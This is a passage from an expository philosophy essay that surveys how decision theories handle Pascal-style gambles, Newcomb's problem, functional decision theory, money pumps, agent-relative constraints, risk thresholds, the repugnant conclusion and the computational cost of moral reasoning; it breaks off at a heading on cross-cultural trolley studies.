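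An expected value theory is timid if it caps value and reckless if it doesn't. Using a cap to refuse the stranger therefore requires turning down one of the devil's swaps, and Beckstead and Thomas describe further problems. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the cap, and someone has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The cap makes the additional years worth almost nothing, so under such a theory she should take the first gamble to avoid one second of misery.

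Timid theories also make distant events matter in strange ways. If many wonderful lives in remote galaxies have already brought the world's total value close to the cap, these theories assign almost no value to greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people. Yet nobody would consider other galaxies when deciding whether to help these people.

Another way to refuse the stranger is to ignore very small probabilities. But any outcome has a tiny probability if described in enough detail, including each of the many ways ten happy years could go. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which uses the best and worst tails of a gamble only to break ties. This version is still timid, because a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

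Reckless theories have problems too. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble that a reckless theory ranks above every prize it can give. The gamble has a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a much larger one, a 1/8 chance of one larger still, and so on forever. Someone who follows the theory would rather give back whatever she wins and play again. A reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite reward above any finite reward for certain. A civilization that followed it might spend nearly everything on research into infinite rewards instead of building a utopia, even as it became more and more confident that the research would fail.

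Recklessness is also hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on plausible assumptions, a person's own preferences will be reckless if she gives a reckless theory any chance of being true, however small, and handles her uncertainty about theories by maximizing expected utility.

The theorem shows that no transitive theory can fit every judgement people make about these offers, since people accept each swap but reject the whole series. But relying only on general principles doesn't remove the difficulty, because the principle that a big enough gain can make up for a tiny extra risk seems as compelling as transitivity, and together they lead to recklessness.

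Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* that a formal theory doesn't have to cover such cases. He compares decision theory to quantum mechanics and general relativity, which physicists trust without applying both to everything. He thinks people may rationally ignore the formula when probabilities are tiny enough or values huge enough, and he declines to give an exact boundary. The philosopher Richard Chappell objects in the comments that anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, with or without a formula. Schwitzgebel answers that it is reasonable not to commit to a response in advance. This may be enough for a person who never expects to face such offers, but it doesn't help someone who has to write a rule for a machine or an institution.

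### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a woman sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A being that predicts people's choices with 99 per cent accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average, given her choice |
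|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Taking only the opaque box gives her an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both gives her an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Yet in each column, taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

Two theories differ on which probabilities belong in the expected utility formula. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each outcome given that she chooses the act. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so the theory recommends doing so. *Causal decision theory* counts only what her act can bring about, and she cannot change what is already in the box. If she assigns probability q, before choosing, to the box being full, then taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking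 both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the theory recommends taking both.

A principle supports each recommendation. A 1984 Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between maximizing conditional expected utility and dominance, the principle that one should take an option that is better whichever state obtains, and sides with dominance. Evidentialists also have arguments. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that causalists have to say rational agents sometimes choose an act less desirable than an available alternative, which seems odd on its face.

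Since both principles are attractive, many philosophers look to other cases to decide between them. In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of having the lesion, so evidential theory seems to recommend abstaining. Most people think someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, as causal theory recommends. Other examples seem to favour evidential theory. Kment concludes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that "a new account is needed to get all cases right."

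DiGiovanni would look at the reasons behind the verdicts instead. He shares the judgement about smoking and thinks the reason for it is that people should not choose by "managing the news", which means acting to get evidence of good outcomes without causing them. If this reason is sound, it also counts against taking only the opaque box. Its support for the judgement about smoking is not enough to make it sound.

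Wolfgang Spohn's argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem uses no intuition about the right choice. He suggests that a woman deliberating in front of the boxes is discovering what she was committed to all along. That commitment influenced the prediction, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. The weak point, as Spohn admits, is the idea that people can be committed to a choice they have never considered.

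Another way to avoid appealing to intuitions is to ask who ends up richer. *Timeless Decision Theory* points out against causalists that evidentialists end up with all the money in Newcomb's problem. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that doing well because of one's opportunities is different from doing well because of one's decisions, since people who take one box usually face a full box while people who take both usually face an empty one. He then offers a new problem in which he thinks the argument from riches succeeds against evidential theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that evidentialists are vindicated by ending up richer, because their success does not generalize. Comparing wealth still requires a judgement about which people to compare, and in which situations.

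### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The police have arrested a woman and her exact copy, and each cares only about her own sentence. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives these figures:

| | Copy stays silent | Copy confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| She confesses | 0 years | 5 years |

Causal theory recommends that the prisoner confess, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever her copy does. But her copy almost certainly makes the same choice, so two prisoners who follow causal theory get five years each. Evidential theory recommends silence, because her silence is evidence that her copy is silent too. Many people agree that she should stay silent but also think that she should smoke in the Smoking Lesion, so neither theory matches both judgements.

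*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares developed, gives both verdicts. An agent who follows it asks what would happen if the theory recommended a given act in her situation. If it recommended silence, she and her copy would both stay silent and serve one year each. If it recommended confessing, they would serve five years each, so it recommends silence. Its recommendation does not affect whether she has the lesion, so it lets her smoke.

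DiGiovanni suspects that many supporters chose the theory's picture of an agent to get these answers. The theory treats an agent as a decision procedure that her copy also runs, so in a sense her choice settles what the copy does. He thinks people should first decide whether they are procedures, using arguments that don't depend on these answers, and he doubts that they are. He says Levinstein and Soares, in a 2017 defence of the theory, suggest this picture and then argue mainly by showing that the theory gets various cases right.

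Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different defence. According to Schwarz, they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and they claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair dilemma. A dilemma is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she acts or would act in it. If their claim is true, the theory's general success supports it, and the verdict about the copy follows from the theory.

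Schwarz, who refereed "Functional Decision Theory" for a philosophy journal, doubts that the paper has an independent measure of success. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz thinks the sense of "fair" in which functional decision theory does better is tailored to the theory.

Schwarz also offers his own cases, including one in which a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed. But he concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational, and that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

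In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A causalist in his position would have no children and be much happier.

Schwarz's other objections don't depend on verdicts about cases. To apply Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. They do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such an impossible supposition, and they acknowledge that this is the main open question. Schwarz also points out that standard decision theories rest on general arguments as well as cases. One can derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic constraints on preferences,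 and he doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt such a derivation.

Finally, he shows that nobody needs a new theory to explain why the woman might stay silent. Suppose she cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own. If the copy stays silent, the two of them serve two years in total if she is silent too, and ten if she confesses. If the copy confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever she does. Causal theory then recommends silence. As with Bernoulli's lottery ticket, changing the utilities gives the desired verdict. DiGiovanni would accept this change only if the woman really does care about her copy.

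### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of offers that a person accepts by her own standards but that together leave her poorer for nothing. One example is used to argue for transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with what she started with and less money. Such arguments seem to test a theory without relying on intuitions about cases, moral or otherwise.

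In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue that a seller can profit from a buyer who follows causal decision theory. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3 and is worth $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average.

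A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway. He knows that at least one box contains money, so before he chooses, he must give at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of containing it. He therefore expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, which is $0.50 more than its price. He ignores what his choice reveals about the box's contents because his choice can't change them.

To make the loss certain, the seller approaches him a day earlier and offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

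The seller does not have to predict very well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The box the buyer chooses is then worth $0.945 on average, but at least one box still seems to him to be worth $1.05 or more.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe several replies a causalist could make. He might say that a truly rational agent is unpredictable, though this is hard to defend for a computer program whose code the seller can read. He might modify his theory, or he might accept that he will lose the money and insist that each choice was right, because he always took the option that looked best given what he could affect.

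Someone can also accept a money pump to keep their judgements about cases. Suppose the dying man thinks each of the devil's swaps is an improvement but would rather have his first ticket than his last. He can keep all these judgements if he gives up transitivity. The devil can then lead him through the 50,000 swaps, charge him $1 to return to the first ticket, and start again. The man may think making a bad trade is worse than having preferences that a devil could exploit.

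Someone facing a money pump can resolve in advance to stop after a certain number of swaps. DiGiovanni thinks that people can avoid many money pumps by making commitments like this, without changing their values or their decision theory. This does not help the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, because they assume that he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

DiGiovanni says his argument arguably undermines most money pump arguments. These arguments show that a pattern of choices is costly, but they don't identify what is wrong with preferring one option to another in any single choice. If he is right, principles such as transitivity lose one of their main advantages over judgements about cases, and support for them depends more on whether they seem true.

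### Whether principles do any better

If we accept principles because they seem true, they rest on intuition too. DiGiovanni accepts this but denies that it leads to an endless demand for further reasons, because some reasons may need no support, or reasons may support one another. He thinks a judgement about a case can neither stand without support nor join in mutual support, because it is only a claim that reasons exist.

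This difference is less clear than it looks. "If A would certainly cause better consequences, you should prefer A" is also a claim about what people should prefer, and it covers many cases at once. DiGiovanni can reply that the principle includes the feature that makes A worth choosing, which is its consequences. But people often cite such a feature when they judge a case. Someone who says that the surgeon must not kill a man for his organs because the man has refused to give them up has given a reason. The argument would then exclude only the judgements of people who cannot say what is wrong with operating.

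Critics can also separate reasons for acting from grounds for believing. If a doctor tells a patient that she has good reason to take a drug, this justifies her in believing that she should take it, though the doctor's statement is not what makes the drug worth taking. Similarly, an intuition that the surgeon must not operate could support a theory without being a reason for the surgeon not to operate. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer by DiGiovanni's account, give such intuitions a lot of weight. They can compare them to seeing a table, which justifies believing that the table is there without further argument. DiGiovanni answers that judging that someone should act involves a claim that further reasons exist, whereas seeing a table does not.

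DiGiovanni would treat the doctor's statement as a predictor and ask how often her similar statements had been right. People can learn to trust an intuition if they often find out whether similar ones were right. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may be unable to say why, but she learns within hours whether she was right. People get no such feedback on their intuitions about copies of themselves or chances of 10⁻²⁰. They have practice in finding reasons that are easy to state, but very little in finding reasons that take years to discover. DiGiovanni says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's intuitions tend to match such reasons before they are found, but he has not seen anyone cite a track record of this kind.

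The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more willing to trust an intuitive verdict. He has argued that nobody can tell whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, because the long-run effects can't be weighed without arbitrary choices. But he is inclined to reject this conclusion and infer that one of his premises is false, although he can't say which. DiGiovanni shares the intuition but thinks it needs a supporting reason. One possible reason is that donors may set aside effects they have no idea how to weigh and act on those they can foresee. Donors who accept this principle have to apply it elsewhere too, including where it counts against projects meant to benefit the distant future.

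The trolley cases could test whether intuitions can track a reason that no one can yet state. Since at least 1985, philosophers have tried to explain why a bystander may turn the trolley onto one man when the surgeon may not kill his visitor. Thomson's loop case ruled out one attractive answer, that the bystander doesn't need the man he kills. If someone eventually finds an explanation that seems right in itself, the intuitions will have tracked a reason for decades before anyone could state it. Until then, DiGiovanni can take the long search as a sign that no such explanation exists.

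## Whether a formal theory can match moral intuitions at all

A decision theory can match the judgement that the surgeon must not kill his visitor, because a large enough penalty for killing makes refusing the best option. Other moral intuitions are harder to capture in a formula, and some contradict each other. Yet people who disagree about which intuitions a theory should match usually assume that some theory could match them.

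### Whose killing, and when

A theory can consequentialize the surgeon's refusal by assigning a penalty of 1,000 points to killing. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) describes how consequentialists use this move against their critics. A critic presents an act that would have the best consequences but is clearly wrong. The consequentialist agrees that it is wrong, adds the violated right to her account of what makes outcomes bad, and concludes that the act would not have the best consequences.

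The penalty for killing has to be worded carefully. Suppose five other surgeons are each about to kill a visitor, and our surgeon can stop them only by killing his own. Many people think he still must not do it. But if the theory subtracts 1,000 points for every killing, whoever commits it, killing his visitor loses 1,000 points and refusing loses 5,000, so killing scores better. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights" because it requires minimizing rights violations.

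To forbid the killing, the theory has to penalize only killings by the person who is choosing. Each surgeon then ranks the same outcomes differently, since for him the worst outcome is that *he* kills someone. Philosophers call such a ranking agent-relative. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore includes this agent-relativity in his definition of a constraint, which prohibits an act even when doing it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. He argues that consequentialism with agent-relative rankings accommodates constraints better than the usual view that they limit the pursuit of good outcomes.

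Even an agent-relative penalty fails, like the earlier 10-point penalty, when the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients. To match Thomson's answer, the penalty has to apply only to what he does now.

| What costs 1,000 points | Kill one to stop five other surgeons from killing | Kill one to save five patients he poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Every killing | kill (−1,000 against −5,000) | kill (−1,000 against −5,000) |
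| Every killing by the agent | refuse (−1,000 against 0) | kill (−1,000 against −5,000) |
| Every killing by the agent's present act | refuse (−1,000 against 0) | refuse (−1,000 against 0) |

The penalty in the bottom row also lets the trolley driver turn the trolley, because otherwise he kills five people now. But it still stops the bystander from turning it, which Thomson thinks he may do. It also has the odd consequence that a surgeon who knows he will kill five people tomorrow unless he kills one today must not kill the one, although he will be the killer either way.

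Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, ask more generally whether decision theory is biased toward consequentialism. They conclude that it is not exclusively consequentialist, because it can accommodate plausible versions of the other ethical theories, but that it may not be ethically neutral, because some variations fit less easily. They also point out that a model can give the right answers without capturing what motivates the theory it models. The surgeon presumably refuses because the young man has a right to his organs, and the number 1,000 does not express that reason.

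### Rules that no single ranking can represent

Some consequentialists have suggested that every moral theory can be consequentialized. Brown proves that this is false if consequentialism means that everyone should maximize the same good. In his model, each act leads to one possible world, and a moral theory specifies which worlds an agent may choose from any finite set. The permissible worlds are always the highest-ranked ones on exactly one complete ranking if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

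- *Agent neutrality*: what is permissible does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice that includes both, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The surgeon's constraint violates agent neutrality. In one world he kills someone and his colleague kills nobody, and in another their roles are reversed. If they must choose between them, each should choose the world where the other kills.

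An obvious response is to rank pairs of a world and a person. One world can then rank below another for the surgeon but above it for his colleague. Brown objects that nothing determines how a world paired with the surgeon compares with a world paired with his colleague, because nobody chooses between such pairs. Many rankings therefore fit the constraint equally well, and none is *the* good that everyone ought to maximize. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends the opposite conclusion, that even agent-neutral consequentialism allows constraints if it assesses outcomes in first-person terms such as "I kill someone".

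This dispute is about what counts as consequentialism. Someone who only wants correct recommendations can use a separate ranking for each agent, whether or not the result counts as consequentialism.

Moral dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. A flat ban on killing leaves the trolley driver with no permissible option, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one best option. A designer could drop completeness and leave the driver's two options unranked against each other. Brown thinks this doesn't help, because an option is one of the best if no other is better, and so it must be permissible. He gives the example of promising a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. She has no complaint if Stonehenge is neither more impressive, less impressive, nor equally impressive.

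Dominance rules out some familiar ideas about how much morality demands. Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. When the options produce 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so both 100 and 80 are permissible. No fixed ranking gives both results, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to tie.

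The common view that people may make pointless sacrifices has the same problem. Brown takes an example from the philosopher Theodore Sider, whose theory permits an act if it maximizes either everyone's total welfare or the total for everyone except the agent. Suppose a woman can choose among these outcomes:

| Outcome | Her welfare | The other person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both benefit | 1 | 1 |
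| Only the other benefits | 0 | 1 |
| Only she benefits | 1 | 0 |

With all three outcomes available, she may benefit both herself and the other person, or only the other person, but not only herself. If she can no longer benefit both, she may benefit either one. Benefiting only herself was wrong when all three outcomes were available but is now permissible, while benefiting only the other person is permissible in either case.

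Brown regards these limits as good for consequentialism. If every moral theory could be restated as a form of consequentialism, "an act is right if it maximizes the good" would mean no more than "an act is right if it is right". Because some theories cannot be, consequentialism makes claims that could be false.

### Fitting everything and explaining nothing

There is a way around Brown's limits, but it makes the theory useless. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) illustrates it with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest never takes the largest piece of cake. He may take the medium piece when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but not when offered only the medium and the small. A ranking of the pieces would have to put medium level with small in the first case and below small in the second.

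One can remove the contradiction by counting "the medium piece when a large one is available" and "the medium piece when it is the largest" as different options. But if an option's description always includes the whole situation, no option appears in more than one choice, and a ranking can fit any pattern of judgements. It only has to give 1 to each option that people judge right in its situation and 0 to every other. Such a theory would match every intuition about the transplant and the trolleys merely by listing them, so a surgeon could not use it to decide a case that nobody had judged yet.

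Dietrich and List propose a representation that includes reasons. It has two parts. One specifies which properties of an option matter in each context, and the other specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, and ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with", then:

x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y

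The only property that matters to the polite guest is being the largest piece on offer, and he prefers a piece without it. When there are three pieces, he may take the small or the medium one, because only the large one has the property. If only the small and medium pieces are on offer, the medium one has it, so he must take the small one. A single rule now covers both choices, and it also applies to a plate of eight pieces.

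The same method handles agent-relative constraints. In Bernard Williams's story, a captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if a traveller called Jim kills the tenth. Dietrich and List describe each option by the number of deaths and by whether it involves killing *by the chooser*. If every option that involves killing by the chooser ranks below every option that doesn't, Jim must decline. Killing the ten is also wrong for the captain, because he is then the chooser. Dietrich and List can also represent moral dilemmas by stipulating that an option involving killing by the chooser does not outweigh or tie with anything. Then if every option involves such killing, as for the trolley driver, none is permissible.

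This is a good reply to the charge that formal theories explain nothing, but it works only if there are limits on which properties can matter. "Being option x in context K" is also a property, and a theory that uses such properties is again just a list of judgements. Dietrich and List suggest excluding them. Even then, a designer who added a new property for every awkward case would end up with something close to a list. One test would be to choose the properties using some of Thomson's cases and check whether they give the right answers in the others.

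The representation also shows that two theories can recommend the same act in every case for different reasons. For example, one theory might require the surgeon to refuse because killing is wrong, and another because his killing someone makes the outcome worse from his point of view. If a decision theory should also get the reasons right, judgements about cases are not enough to test it.

### Constraints when the outcome is uncertain

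Thomson's surgeon knows that operating will kill his visitor, but real surgeons, drivers and judges rarely know whether they will kill or punish an innocent person. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what an absolute ban implies for an act with probability p of violating it.

If any chance of killing someone makes an act wrong, the ban on killing determines almost every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a way of writing such a ban into expected utility theory by giving each act two scores, one for violations of the ban and one for everything else. The second score counts only when acts tie on the first. The theory would therefore reject an ambulance route with a one-in-a-billion higher chance of killing a pedestrian, even if that route would save a million more patients. Almost anything a person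 does might kill someone, so ties are rare and the second score hardly ever matters.

Lee-Stronach tries to avoid this by combining the two scores with a rule that ignores very small probabilities. The rule permits driving an ambulance, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities has a serious downside for rational decision-making. One difficulty, as with Pascal's mugging, is that any risk can be divided into possibilities small enough to ignore.

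If the ban instead applied only when p is exactly 1, it would almost never apply, because people are almost never certain of anything.

The remaining option is a threshold. A theory might forbid any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and judge other acts by their consequences. Any particular figure seems arbitrary, but a worse problem is that permissible risks add up to impermissible ones. Two independent acts that each carry a 4 per cent risk are both allowed, but the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so doing both seems to be forbidden.

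Jackson and Smith (2006) press this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case about two skiers. Each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. He may shoot someone who is trying to kill the ten, but not someone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being unaware, which is below the threshold, so he may shoot either. If the skiers line up so that he can hit both with one bullet, that single act has a 7.84 per cent risk of killing at least one unaware skier, so the threshold forbids it. It is hard to believe that he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

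Courts face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Huemer considers the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If a court convicts 100 defendants and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one is innocent. A judge can accept each verdict and still know that the system punishes innocent people.

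Aboodi, Borer and Enoch responded in 2008 that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. Each skier faces only a 4 per cent risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both, with any number of bullets. Huemer replies that the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person. Strangely, the limit would also allow someone to impose a 4.9 per cent risk of death on each of 1,000 innocent people, which would kill 49 of them on average, but not to impose a 5.1 per cent risk on one.

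Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* rejects thresholds and treats killing under uncertainty as part of a wider decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Lee-Stronach showed that ordinary expected utility can represent an absolute ban without an infinite penalty. This requires the value of saving lives to level off below some maximum, and the penalty for killing an innocent person to exceed that maximum. If the maximum is 100 and the penalty is 1,000, no number of lives justifies an act certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk below 10 per cent.

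This approach gives the marksman the same advice however many bullets he has, but the advice is odd. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50, saving twenty is worth 75, and each further ten adds half as much as the ten before.

| The marksman's choice | Value of lives saved | Expected cost of killing innocents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither skier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 50 | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 | 10 |
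| Shoot both | 75 | 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 | −5 |

Suppose a man can shoot two skiers to stop each from setting off a deadly avalanche. If a theory limits how much value saving lives can have, it implies that he should shoot one skier and let the other's avalanche kill ten people. He should have shot the second skier if the first had stayed at home, but saving the first group has used up much of that value. The caps that people use to refuse Pascal's mugging lead to similar results.

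Giving every life the same value would solve this, but the ban would no longer be absolute. If each life is worth 5, shooting both skiers scores 100 − 80 = 20, twice as much as shooting one. But saving 201 people is then worth 1,005, which justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. Within expected utility theory with finite penalties, a designer can have a ban that no number of lives outweighs or a rule that values each rescue independently, but not both. Many people who condemn the transplant would accept some limit to the ban, and for them a rule that values each rescue independently may be good enough.

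Others doubt that expected utility is the right framework for risk. It assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on how likely other outcomes were. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger, pulls the trigger and hits an empty chamber. She is unharmed, but he seems to have wronged her, which he would not have done with an unloaded gun. A designer could make the theory fit this intuition by treating "unharmed after a serious risk" as a separate and worse outcome. But that puts more of the situation into the description of each outcome, which again risks letting the theory fit any intuition.

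The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes assessing the social system that produces risks rather than assessing each risk alone. His principle is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The principle fits driving, where pedestrians face danger from cars but also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Its implications for the marksman are less clear, since he and the skiers may not belong to any such system.

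### Judgements that cannot all be right

Some moral intuitions conflict even when nothing is uncertain. In a famous example, a million people each have a welfare of 100, where anything above zero makes a life worth living. Someone can raise them all to 101 and also create another million people with a welfare of 1 each. This seems to be an improvement, since everyone who already existed is better off and the new people have lives worth living. She can then bring all two million people to 52, which also seems to be an improvement because it raises total welfare and removes the inequality.

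| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 million at 101 and 1 million at 1 | 102 million | 51 |
| 2 million at 52 | 104 million | 52 |

If both steps are improvements, transitivity implies that two million people at 52 are better than one million at 100. Repeating the steps gives four million people at 28, then eight million at 16 and sixteen million at 10. After ten rounds there are about a billion people at 4.09. With steps of this size, welfare never falls below 4, but smaller steps take it lower. It approaches 0.04 if she raises existing people by 0.01, creates new people at 0.01 and adds 0.01 to the average when she equalizes.

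The result is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Most people find it hard to accept, but they tend to accept transitivity and each step that leads to it. These judgements contradict one another whatever formula a theory uses, so choosing different utilities cannot remove the conflict.

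Every way of avoiding this conclusion has another counterintuitive implication. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare can reject the step that creates new people, since it lowers the average from 100 to 51. But she then has to prefer adding one person in agony, at −100, to adding a thousand people with good lives, at 50. Added to the original million, the one person lowers the average by about 0.0002, while the thousand lower it by about 0.05.

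She might instead count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level, such as 10. Each person's score is then their welfare minus 10, and creating the second million lowers the total score from 90 million to 82 million. But creating a hundred people at 1 scores −900, while creating one person at −100 scores −110. The theory again ranks the life of agony above lives that are worth living. Giving up transitivity avoids these results, but it exposes her to money pumps.

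Proposals of this kind fail because the intuitions they try to satisfy conflict. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet all of a set of conditions that seem hard to deny. Some of his conditions are much weaker than the steps above. A designer has to decide which of the intuitions to give up, because neither more intuitions about populations nor better mathematics can help her satisfy them all.

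In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and more than twenty other researchers in philosophy and economics published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory of population ethics can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in the field. They did not claim that the conclusion is true. The signatories include defenders of quite different theories, so the statement is some evidence that experts can agree to stop requiring a theory to match a strong and common intuition, even if they disagree about which theory to accept.

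### The cost of computing the answer

A consistent theory that fits every chosen intuition may still be impossible to follow exactly, because working out its recommendations could take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how the time and memory needed to solve moral problems grow with the size of the problem.

He introduces the issue with a salad bar. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious and still taste terrible together, so a diner has to consider combinations. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, she could check each ingredient once and take the ones she liked. Thirty ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1 salads, more than a billion, and imagining one per second would take her 34 years. A computer that checked a billion per second would finish in about a second, but would need 13 days for 50 ingredients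 and more than 36 years for 60.

Moral decisions can have the same structure. A health ministry may have to choose which of 60 programmes to fund, and a vaccination campaign may do more good if the ministry also funds rural clinics. If the programmes can affect one another in any way, checking every combination is the only sure way to find the best one.

Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that always solves an NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists. Choosing the best salad is NP-hard. Some problems are *undecidable*, which means no program can solve every instance, however long it runs.

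Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable. Consequentialists have to search through combinations of actions and predict their effects in situations they can only partly observe. Deontologists can check some rules without predicting the distant future, as a surgeon can with "do not kill". But general rules also require an agent to interpret words, draw logical inferences and anticipate what other people will do, and each of these can be intractable. For virtue ethics, the difficulty is learning good character from examples. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

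This conclusion is about finding the best answer in the worst case. Many ordinary cases are easy. It's easy to see, for example, what a theory with a large penalty for killing implies about the transplant. In harder cases, an agent can settle for a good answer. The diner could pick a decent salad in seconds, and the ministry could probably find a sound budget in an afternoon. But a designer who chooses a theory because it matches people's intuitions exactly should check whether the approximation matches them too. A shortcut that usually finds nearly the best budget might occasionally violate a constraint that the exact theory would respect.

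*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a tradeoff for agents with limited resources. They can represent more of the people and relationships a decision affects, which the paper calls breadth, or follow the consequences further, which it calls depth. Breadth is the number of parties plus the number of links between them. The surgeon, his visitor and the five patients make 7 parties with up to 21 links, for a breadth of up to 28. With 70 parties, breadth can reach 2,485, so ten times as many people can require almost ninety times the breadth. An agent with fixed resources has to treat some people as a group or stop predicting sooner.

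On this account, two people with the same values can disagree about a case because one considers more of those affected and the other looks further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues treat moral theories as strategies that work well under different limits, so a simple rule against killing may be the best strategy for someone who must decide quickly. They argue that an AI system that imitates human judgements could inherit human limits along with human values, and that its moral reasoning should expand as its resources grow. To follow this advice, designers would need to know which intuitions are shortcuts. People's reluctance to kill one person to save five could be a shortcut for when they can't be sure the five will live, or they might still endorse it with unlimited time to think.

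## How much intuitions differ between cultures

Anyone who wants a decision theory to match moral intuitions, whether those shared across cultures or those of one culture, has to know which intuitions vary between cultures. Most of the evidence comes from trolley cases, which researchers have presented to people in dozens of countries.

### Trolley cases in 42 countries

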